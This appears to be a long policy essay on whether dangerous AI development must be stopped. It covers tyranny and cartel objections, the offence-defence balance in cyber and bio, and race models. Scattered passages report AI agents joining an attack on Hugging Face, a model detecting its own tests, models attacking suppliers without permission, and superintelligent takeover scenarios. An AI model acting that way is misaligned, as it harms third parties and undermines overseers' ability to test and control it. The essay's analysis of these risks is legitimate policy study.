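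Buterin doesn't claim that defence is enough. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, he warned that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and leave very little margin for error. He wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good", and Bitcoinist reported that he also called for strong liability and regulatory safeguards.

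*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. But the paper presents adaptation as a complement to such controls.

### The critics after the incidents of 2026

In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the "normal technology" framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He said he took this possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the kind of evidence that could change his mind. It isn't decisive, because a doubling is not necessarily a discontinuity, and sceptics have pointed out that Anthropic's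 spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor also responded to the attack on Hugging Face in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think OpenAI could have prevented the attack with known methods of AI control, which means securing AI agents so that they can't do serious harm even if they try. They expect prevention to get harder as agents become more capable, and think companies will need better methods, usable tools based on existing research, and organisational changes to make sure that staff use them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

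These proposals bring Narayanan and Kapoor closer to MacCarthy and Beier, who want to regulate the development process. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised defences far downstream of the model, but these proposals apply inside the companies that build it. The proposals still don't amount to a ban, and Narayanan and Kapoor remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities.

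Not everyone accepts the comparison with earlier technologies. Derek Thompson, a journalist, agrees that AI has had little effect on jobs so far, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he argues that AI can develop capabilities that even its developers don't expect. He thinks this could justify extraordinary rules against releasing dangerous products. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* points out that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike any before it. It nevertheless suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about policy, because it would be especially foolish to slow down defences against something so unusual while adversaries speed up.

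These critics deny that misuse makes long-term prevention necessary, but they mostly don't deny it for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if future AI is superintelligent, limiting who can build it looks appealing and is "possibly even a necessary" step. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, since humanity has long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines smarter than itself. She suspects that many advocates of permanent controls are really worried about takeover, and talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable.

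Some measures help in one future and do harm in the other, so a government that doesn't know which is coming faces a dilemma. Releasing open-weight models spreads defensive tools and prevents monopoly, but it could also put a superintelligence beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend releasing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, since nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

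### An enforcer that nobody can remove

To stop dangerous AI development everywhere, an authority would have to find hidden projects and overpower their owners, who might include a nuclear-armed state. Whoever controlled that authority would have excellent surveillance and more force than any government. An ambitious leader could seize it, or its own officials could use it for other purposes. Tyrannies have usually ended through defeat, revolt or the death of the tyrant. A world regime with no foreign enemies, surveillance that exposed every conspiracy and an orderly succession might never end, which would make it nearly as permanent as extinction.

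Bostrom, whose work is central to the case for prevention, acknowledges this danger. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Bostrom also warns that building the machinery of "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

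His most extreme illustration, a response to weapons that anyone could make at home, has everyone on Earth wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. Frontier AI still needs enormous data centres, so inspectors could monitor those and chip factories without intruding on private life. But the cheaper AI development gets, the more people they would have to watch, as in Toner's world of home-made nuclear bombs. The tyranny objection is therefore much stronger against a restriction that has to last for centuries than against one that lasts five years.

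However, a short restriction may last longer than intended. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new digital technology will prompt similar demands, until governments have permanently wider powers over what people can build, publish and research. They ask supporters of extraordinary measures where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every model release or restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

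Kapoor and Narayanan describe a mixed American history. Terrorism after the invention of dynamite contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance. The government later tried to control encryption software with export rules and proposals for built-in backdoors, and it began a criminal investigation of a programmer. But courts and later officials undid the restrictions. A world authority might have no court above it to overturn its restrictions.

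Kapoor and Narayanan also object that rules on AI companies burden people who are not responsible for the harm. This objection is fair when a criminal misuses a product, but it is much weaker when the danger is that a company will lose control of its own system, because the company would then be responsible.

The main reply to the tyranny objection is that an unrestrained race could end in tyranny too. If Amadori is right, the first company or state to build an obedient superintelligence could rule the world permanently, with no treaty to limit it. An authority that only prevented superintelligence would not have one itself. The United States and China could also inspect each other without a world authority, at least at first. Buterin seems to see the danger on both sides. According to Unchained, he complains that both accelerationists and their opponents have too many plans for "giving a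 small group of people extreme and opaque power".

A simple formula shows why the comparison matters. Let R be the amount by which prevention reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, T the chance that prevention leads to permanent tyranny, and T₀ the chance that an unrestrained race does. If permanent tyranny is k times as bad as the catastrophe, prevention is worth its political risk when

R > k(T − T₀)

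With k at 0.8, T at 10% and no risk of tyranny from a race, prevention has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 8 percentage points. If a race itself carries a 6% risk of tyranny, a reduction of more than 3.2 points is enough. (The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out all the other costs of prevention.)

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this way of deciding. They argue that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because we have neither similar past events nor a precise model to calculate them from, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is attractive, but it doesn't clearly favour developers, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can just as reasonably refuse to be part of a private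 company's gamble.

In most versions, the tyranny objection is that prevention may be necessary but would do too much harm to be worthwhile. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, makes a less dramatic objection of the same kind. Ball supports laws throughout the world to keep humans in practical control of AI development. He fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to much broader rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous and stop progress in fields such as biomedicine, with no regard for the harm to economic growth and national security. He compares this to how parts of the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

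### A cartel, or companies marking their own homework

Within three days of Amodei publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. As an answer, the newspaper cited the economist George Stigler's earlier argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

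The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* applies this suspicion to pacing. AI companies spend huge sums on training because they fear their rivals will overtake them. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less. Regulation would also cost small companies proportionately more than large ones, and an agreement with China could remove the threat of cheap Chinese open-weight models.

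The magazine compares this with the plans of Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted trade associations to keep prices up during the Great Depression. Railway companies once lobbied to be required to publish their rates, so that no cartel member could secretly undercut the others. Outside evaluators could similarly make sure that no AI company secretly trains faster than agreed. But a sincere safety agreement needs the same checks, so the resemblance doesn't show whether Amodei is proposing that or a cartel.

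The ties between Anthropic and its evaluators are more troubling. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative notes that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

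The magazine also makes a practical argument for open models. When Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the attack on its systems, it could not use Anthropic's models because their guardrails blocked cybersecurity work. It used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model, instead.

Amodei's supporters can point to his record on small companies. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly called for lighter burdens on companies that are not at the frontier, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A rule that slows only the most capable developers also helps those behind them catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel would want. But chip controls hold back the developers who are behind, and so would the crackdown Anthropic wants on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs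 of a stronger one.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced his legal proposals and the company's 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The rise is only weak evidence for the sceptics' claim of a cartel, because a 14-day wait is a small burden on Anthropic and investors could have had other reasons to buy.

The American Conservative compares the alliance behind pacing to the one between bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. But the bootleggers' profits were no evidence that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The cartel objection is that these particular rules would harm the public too much. That is a good reason to keep the companies from writing them, but it doesn't settle whether something has to stop dangerous AI.

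Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, has nearly the opposite complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but only the supervisors have the government and the threat of large fines behind them.

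Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

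This is an argument for stronger prevention by a government that can enforce its rules. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) gives a good example of why voluntary restraint isn't enough. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good its Astra model was at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway.

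Amodei's later proposals address part of Karpf's complaint because they would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's lobbying in Congress may be a better guide to its intentions than these proposals. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that the company had been circulating there. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged it similar to the existing FRONTIER Act proposal but weaker. He thought Amodei's eventual response was better than the company's first explanations, but still found the situation troubling.

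### Moving the danger elsewhere

Even well-written rules made in good faith could do harm if they covered only some developers. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would move development to places where people are less careful, because researchers and investors would go to countries without one. On her account, the world would lose time as well as influence over them.

The harm from projects moving to escape a law depends on how many move and how lax supervision is where they go. Suppose every project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new law reduces this to 4% for those that stay. Projects that leave have a 30% chance because nobody supervises them. If one in ten leaves, the average risk per project still falls from 10% to 6.6%. The law raises the average risk only if more than about 23% of projects leave. A frontier company would find it hard to move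 its data centres, but a small team that rents computing power could leave quickly.

Belrose's objection counts against a pause that slows only careful developers, and a worldwide agreement would largely avoid it. The objection is consistent with the view that something has to stop reckless developers everywhere.

People who want the United States to slow down first have a more direct reply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. But the slowdown would have this effect only as long as Chinese companies depend on copying, and a company that leaves the United States takes its knowledge with it.

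## Whether aligned AI can defend against dangerous AI

If aligned AI could reliably defeat dangerous AI, the world could survive reckless developers without stopping them. Barten bets that it can't, while Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences available. Both are judging the balance between offence and defence. The cyberattacks and security tests of 2026 provide some evidence about that balance in cybersecurity, but much less for engineered diseases and almost none for superintelligence.

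### What decides the balance

Measures of the balance between attack and defence usually compare costs. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) divide what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. If a hospital spends $1 million on security and a gang needs $50,000 for an even chance of breaking in, the ratio is 20 to 1. A high ratio makes attacks easier, but sufficiently rich defenders may still win. If aligned systems ran on 99% of the world's AI hardware and a dangerous system on the other 1%, the defence could in principle hold at any ratio below 99 to 1.

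The defence also has to be in place when the attack comes. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that in July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned that attackers could now do in minutes some work that once took weeks. The agency plans a national defence system run by AI agents, but admits it will be difficult to deliver. Until that system is running, an organisation that takes a month to install a security update is exposed for that month, however good the update is.

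In an ordinary computer break-in, the attacker often has to succeed at several steps, and the defender can recover from some failures. An attacker who needs ten steps to reach the valuable files, and has a 90% chance of completing each one unnoticed, gets through about 35% of the time. A company that loses a server can restore it from a backup. But nobody can recover from an attack that kills everyone, so defenders would have to stop every such attack. A defence that stops 99.9% of them has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attacks.

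Finally, defenders have to avoid doing damage. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that they can't use AI agents as freely as attackers do. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the obstacle is usually organisational, because a defensive agent that shuts down the wrong machine can hurt the business it protects. Chismon therefore suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, which often means having the agent advise a human. The guardian AI that dynomight describes would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

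### More spending can help the attacker first and the defender later

AI will make both attackers and defenders more capable, and Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this will usually change the balance between them. They compare defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

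Their model of software works in the same way. Suppose a system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, and each side finds its flaws at random. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has about 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has about 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has only about 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better tools for finding flaws would make the world more dangerous for a while and then safer.

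Two of the model's simplifications matter a lot for AI. It assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but similar AI tools may find similar flaws. This would favour the defender, because the attacker would know of fewer flaws that the defender had missed. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. AI now writes a great deal of software, so defenders may have to find flaws faster than AI creates them to reach the safe end of the curve.

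In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once the defender finds it, but in practice someone still has to write a fix and install it on every affected machine.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The best evidence of what AI attackers can do comes from a test that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It told AI models to obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and gave them no further instructions.

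Two OpenAI models did this without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because GPT-6.2 Astra had only 12 runs, its true success rate on this network could be as low as about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

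The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to notice the intruder and respond.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
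- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

The result therefore shows that a strong but passive defence is no longer enough against the best models, at least once they have a foothold. It doesn't show how these models would do against defenders using equally good AI, which matters most for the argument that aligned AI can protect the world. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said that the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

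But many organisations don't have a capable security team, and Haigh thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year to use a new model before attackers can run something similar without safeguards.

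### What attackers did in 2026

Actual attacks were much less sophisticated than AISI's test. In November the NCSC warned about free AI hacking tools such as ARTEX, which companies had originally used to test their own security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that attackers using these tools were getting in through default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, rather than by exploiting new or known flaws. Good security practice would close most of these routes. The NCSC's annual report is consistent with this, since 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

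This is encouraging, because it means defenders could stop most current attacks with methods they already have. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if they did. Attackers have no reason to use harder methods while easy ones work, and AISI's test suggests that the best models can carry out quite difficult attacks. The NCSC also sees only the attacks that somebody detects and reports, so its figures probably leave out some of the most skilful.

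It is also unclear whether attackers are winning overall. A Reuters survey of 16 security firms found that breaches had risen by 30% to 100% in a year, and some firms were turning victims away. But ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI* notes that two of the firms saw no increase, and that a third, Rapid7, found more low-level attacks but no increase in severe ones.

Fixing flaws has become cheap too. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at about $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. That cost is not really comparable with the $168 for a break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra, because an intruder needs only one route into a network and the contest's defenders left 27 flaws unpatched.

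### The PHP flaws

The clearest race between AI-assisted defence and attack began in August 2026, when researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's models to find two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In some setups, the flaws could let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found them independently with AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Such overlap favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it also suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found the same flaws.

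PHP's developers planned to release a fix together with other companies, but the details leaked two days early, so they rushed the fix out on 21 October. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that decoy servers at Amazon had already recorded attempted attacks four days before the announcement. Millions of attempts soon followed. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation.

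Defenders deserve some of the credit. The internet company Cloudflare was already protecting its customers about nine hours before the announcement, and some organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fix. But the flaws were hard to exploit. An attacker had to know how a particular server's copy of PHP was laid out in memory, and usually couldn't find out without crashing it. Attackers might have done enormous damage in the same few days with a flaw that was just as common but easier to exploit.

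Installing the fix was the weakest part of the defence. When the news broke, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received official updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The foundation that maintains PHP had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Installing the fix also doesn't protect passwords that have already been stolen. In one network linked to the US government, an intruder used the flaws to reach a firewall's management server, decrypted a password stored there, and then tried passwords on every user account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that attackers may use stolen passwords weeks later, when the victims think the incident is over.

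AI helped the defenders find these flaws in time, but the world was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. The episode provides little evidence about attackers who find a flaw first and keep it secret.

### Why biology is harder to defend

A company can copy a software fix onto millions of machines in hours, and withdraw it if it breaks something. A vaccine has to be given to people one at a time, after trials that show it is safe and that it works. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. By then covid had killed more than 1.5 million people. Better AI could have saved very little of that time by designing the vaccine faster, because the design took only days.

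An attacker using a disease may also need months to prepare, but the defender usually can't start on a vaccine until people fall ill and doctors identify the cause. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even at that speed, if infections doubled every five days and nothing slowed the spread, 50 infections would become about 50 million before the vaccine was ready. Manufacturers would then still have to make billions of doses.

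Slowing the spread greatly reduces the number of infections. If infections doubled every ten days instead, the 50 would become about 50,000. Good masks and cleaner indoor air can slow many airborne diseases, even when nobody knows which disease is coming. Toner wants governments to prepare these and other defences in advance. The defender also doesn't have to protect everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak starts to shrink once about two thirds of people are immune. But an attacker might release several diseases, or one that spreads faster.

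Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their model gives a reason why the answer might be different for pathogens than for software. In the model, growing investment eventually favours the defender only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full coverage reliably stops the attack at each point. A defender could in principle remove every flaw from a piece of software, but nobody can remove every weakness from the human body, so biodefence depends on barriers, medicines and keeping dangerous tools away from attackers.

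Keeping the tools from people who would misuse them is difficult when the models are open-weight. In October 2026 AISI tested a safeguard that leaves dangerous material out of the training data for AI models that work with proteins. The safeguard worked and did little harm to the models' legitimate abilities, but AISI warned that someone who downloaded a model might be able to undo it with further training.

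### Whether this carries over to superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI accept that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from the misuse of AI, including cyberattacks and new biological weapons. But they don't think it would survive a misaligned superintelligence, and they consider a halt the only acceptable answer to that danger. One alternative they reject is giving defenders the best AI early, partly because nobody yet knows how to align the advanced AI those defenders would need.

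Another reason to expect defence to fail doesn't depend on who controls the defending AI. A superintelligence would probably invent many new technologies, and an attacker could choose the one that was hardest to defend against. If there were 20, and each had an independent 5% chance of being both catastrophic and practically unstoppable, the chance that at least one was would be 64%. Being able to defend against the others wouldn't help. This is close to Bostrom's worry about a vulnerable world, except that AI could make the dangerous discoveries arrive much closer together in time.

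The PHP flaws are a small example of how greater intelligence can create new ways to attack. People had identified some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. A researcher at Wiz told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a smarter attacker makes N larger as well as finding more of the N flaws, so a defender who has fixed everything a human could exploit may still be far from safe.

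Some defences might hold against any level of intelligence. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets a given requirement, and a valid proof remains valid however clever the attacker is. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, reports that Anthropic used it to check more than 100 open-source software libraries and found bugs that years of testing had missed. But a proof covers only what people thought to specify. It won't stop an attacker who bribes an employee, damages the hardware or releases a disease.

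The main argument on the other side is that a dangerous superintelligence would have other AIs to contend with. If many AIs had similar abilities, any one that tried to seize weapons or an unusual amount of computing power would alarm the rest, and they could react as fast as it moved. Even those that didn't care about humans would have good reason to react, because they could be victims too. This is the fifth survival story that Cappelen and colleagues accepted. It can work even if defence takes more resources than attack, as long as the defending systems have enough extra resources to make up the difference.

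History gives this view some support. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology seldom shifts the balance much, citing a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* calls this stability interesting but argues that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear missiles, for example, are extremely hard to stop, yet nobody has fired one in war, because the victim could fire back. The threat of retaliation might also restrain an AI that wanted to survive, but it wouldn't restrain a person who had no wish to survive.

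Mutual checking also fails if most of the AIs share the same fault. A few companies supply most of the strongest models, so thousands of guards that seem independent could be copies of one system. They could then all miss the same attack, or join it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

The models best able to defend networks have not been trustworthy so far. In September 2026 AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that later solved Zero Energy, attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In a separate incident, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Before aligned AI can defend the world, someone has to make an AI that is both this capable and reliably aligned. People who rely on defence therefore need alignment research to succeed even more than people who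 rely on a ban do.

### What evidence would settle it

For software, the most useful experiment would use AI for both attack and defence. AISI already plans a version of Zero Energy in which models start from outside the network as well as inside. It could add AI defenders that use the same model as the attackers, then give both sides more and more computing power. If Garfinkel and Dafoe are right, the attackers' success should rise at first and then fall. If it kept rising up to the largest computing budget anyone could afford, the case for relying on defence would be much weaker. Repeating the test with defenders that had to ask permission before shutting anything down would measure how much this restriction weakened the defence.

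Data from real networks would matter just as much. Researchers could measure the share of flaws found by one AI model that other models also find, and whether AI is removing flaws faster than new code adds them. They could also compare how long it takes to fix 99% of affected machines with how long it takes attackers to exploit a new flaw. If fixing the machines still took months while the time to exploit a flaw fell to hours, better AI for finding flaws would not be enough.

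To test defenses against biological threats, governments could run realistic drills, from the first unexplained illness to the last vaccine dose, and measure how much masks and clean air slow the spread of existing diseases. A safe drill can't reproduce a disease designed to defeat those measures, so good results would show only that society was ready for the diseases it had anticipated.

Nobody can test a defence against superintelligence before superintelligence exists. The closest substitute would be to set AI defenders against a more capable AI attacker and measure how many more resources they need to hold it off. If defenders one generation behind the attacker could win with three times its computing power, and those two generations behind needed ten times, a world with many aligned systems might be able to contain a slightly better dangerous one. If no amount of extra computing power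 could make up for a gap of two generations, the defenders would have to keep any reckless developer from getting that far ahead.

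## Whether safety research lowers risk while developers race

If defenders have to stay close to the most capable AI, careful developers have to race as well. Safety research makes each advance less dangerous, but developers may respond by making larger advances. Whether alignment work lowers the total risk depends partly on how much of the extra safety developers trade for speed.

### A model of the race

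In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of precautions.

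A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

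s = μ / (en)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

When μ is 1.5 and the teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 25% with two teams and 70% with five. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Their most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. If the two bitter rivals each learn their own capability, the risk doubles to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If they also learn each other's, it rises to about 52%, because a leader takes chances when its rival is close behind. Anthropic had a related worry in November 2026, when it redacted much of METR's study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish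 said the details were commercially sensitive and might also show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The model isn't an argument against safety testing, because its teams already know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, and real developers don't. A test showing that a system is more dangerous than developers thought could make them slow down.

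The model also leaves out a lot. In it, one team takes everything, the race happens in a single moment, and nobody learns from accidents. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that developers have some incentive to be safe because their AI has to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator.

### Adding safety research

The model has no variable for safety research, but one is easy to add. Research could make a shortcut less dangerous, or it could reduce the time a developer saves by taking it. The table shows how each change would affect the two bitter rivals, and what would happen if a regulator stopped them from becoming less careful.

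| What changes | Precautions each team takes (0 to 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 25% |
| Research halves the danger of every shortcut | 0 | 50% |
| Research halves the danger, and a regulator requires precautions of at least 0.75 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| Research halves the speed gained from every shortcut | 1 | 0 |

When research halves the danger, the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 0.5 × (1 − s). Cutting corners adds less danger for each team, and winning is worth more because the AI is more likely to work. The benefit of cutting corners would equal the harm at s = μ/(en) − 1, which is below zero here, so both teams drop all their precautions. The research doubles the total risk, although it would have made each team safer if neither had changed its precautions.

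This is the simplest form of the backfire claim. Research that doubles the risk in an unregulated race halves it under a rule, as the regulator's row shows, so the claim depends heavily on whether there are enforceable limits.

But the teams can give up only so much safety. If research removed 90% of the danger instead of half, they would still drop all their precautions, but the chance of disaster would be only 10%. In this example, research lowers the total risk without a regulator once it removes more than three quarters of the danger. Research that makes shortcuts less useful, which amounts to reducing the alignment tax, doesn't have this problem.

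Real companies won't react this strongly. They have employees who might resign, customers who might leave and laws to obey, and none of them calculates its precautions this exactly. The model makes it plausible that competition cancels some of the benefit of safety research, but it can't show how much.

### Spending safety on speed

The political scientist Robert Trager and co-authors treat the same problem as a tradeoff between safety and performance. A developer that can make its AI safe for less money can spend the savings on making it even safer, more powerful, or both, and competition pushes the developer towards more power.

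A simpler calculation shows how much extra speed would cancel the benefit. Suppose that

yearly risk = speed × hazard per unit of speed

and that a developer moving at a speed of 1 has a 10% risk each year. Research then halves the hazard.

| Speed after the research | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% |
| 50% faster | 7.5% |
| Twice as fast | 10% |

The developer can therefore go quite a lot faster and still be safer than before. If it more than doubles its speed, it ends up worse off. (If the danger comes from reaching each new level of capability, however long that takes, going faster brings the same danger sooner and leaves less time to prepare for it.)

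METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which gives a rough idea of actual speeds. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* dates the speed-up to October 2025 and gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Safety research would have had to halve the hazard per unit of progress since then just to keep the yearly risk constant. The required cut would be 23% at the low end of the range and 67% at the high end. Nobody has measured whether safety research achieved this. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with AI research, so developers did not speed up mainly because they felt safer.

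Working hours offer a looser comparison. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the end of the century. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people work roughly twice as long as he expected. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, argues that competing firms use higher productivity to produce more because a firm that shortened its hours would fall behind its competitors. Dasdan sees AI developers in a similar trap. Annual hours in industrialised countries did fall, however, from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, and research that Dasdan cites attributes most of the difference between European and American hours to labour regulation. Workers can evidently take some of the gain as shorter hours, especially when a rule binds every employer.

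The pressure could be much stronger between states. Amadori's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a race between superpowers that ends in one of the dangers from *The Three Filters*. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, such states have an enmity of about 1, meaning that each considers a rival's victory about as bad as a disaster, because it expects to lose its independence if a rival succeeds. Above 1, a state would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out that case.

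### Whether alignment work is capabilities work

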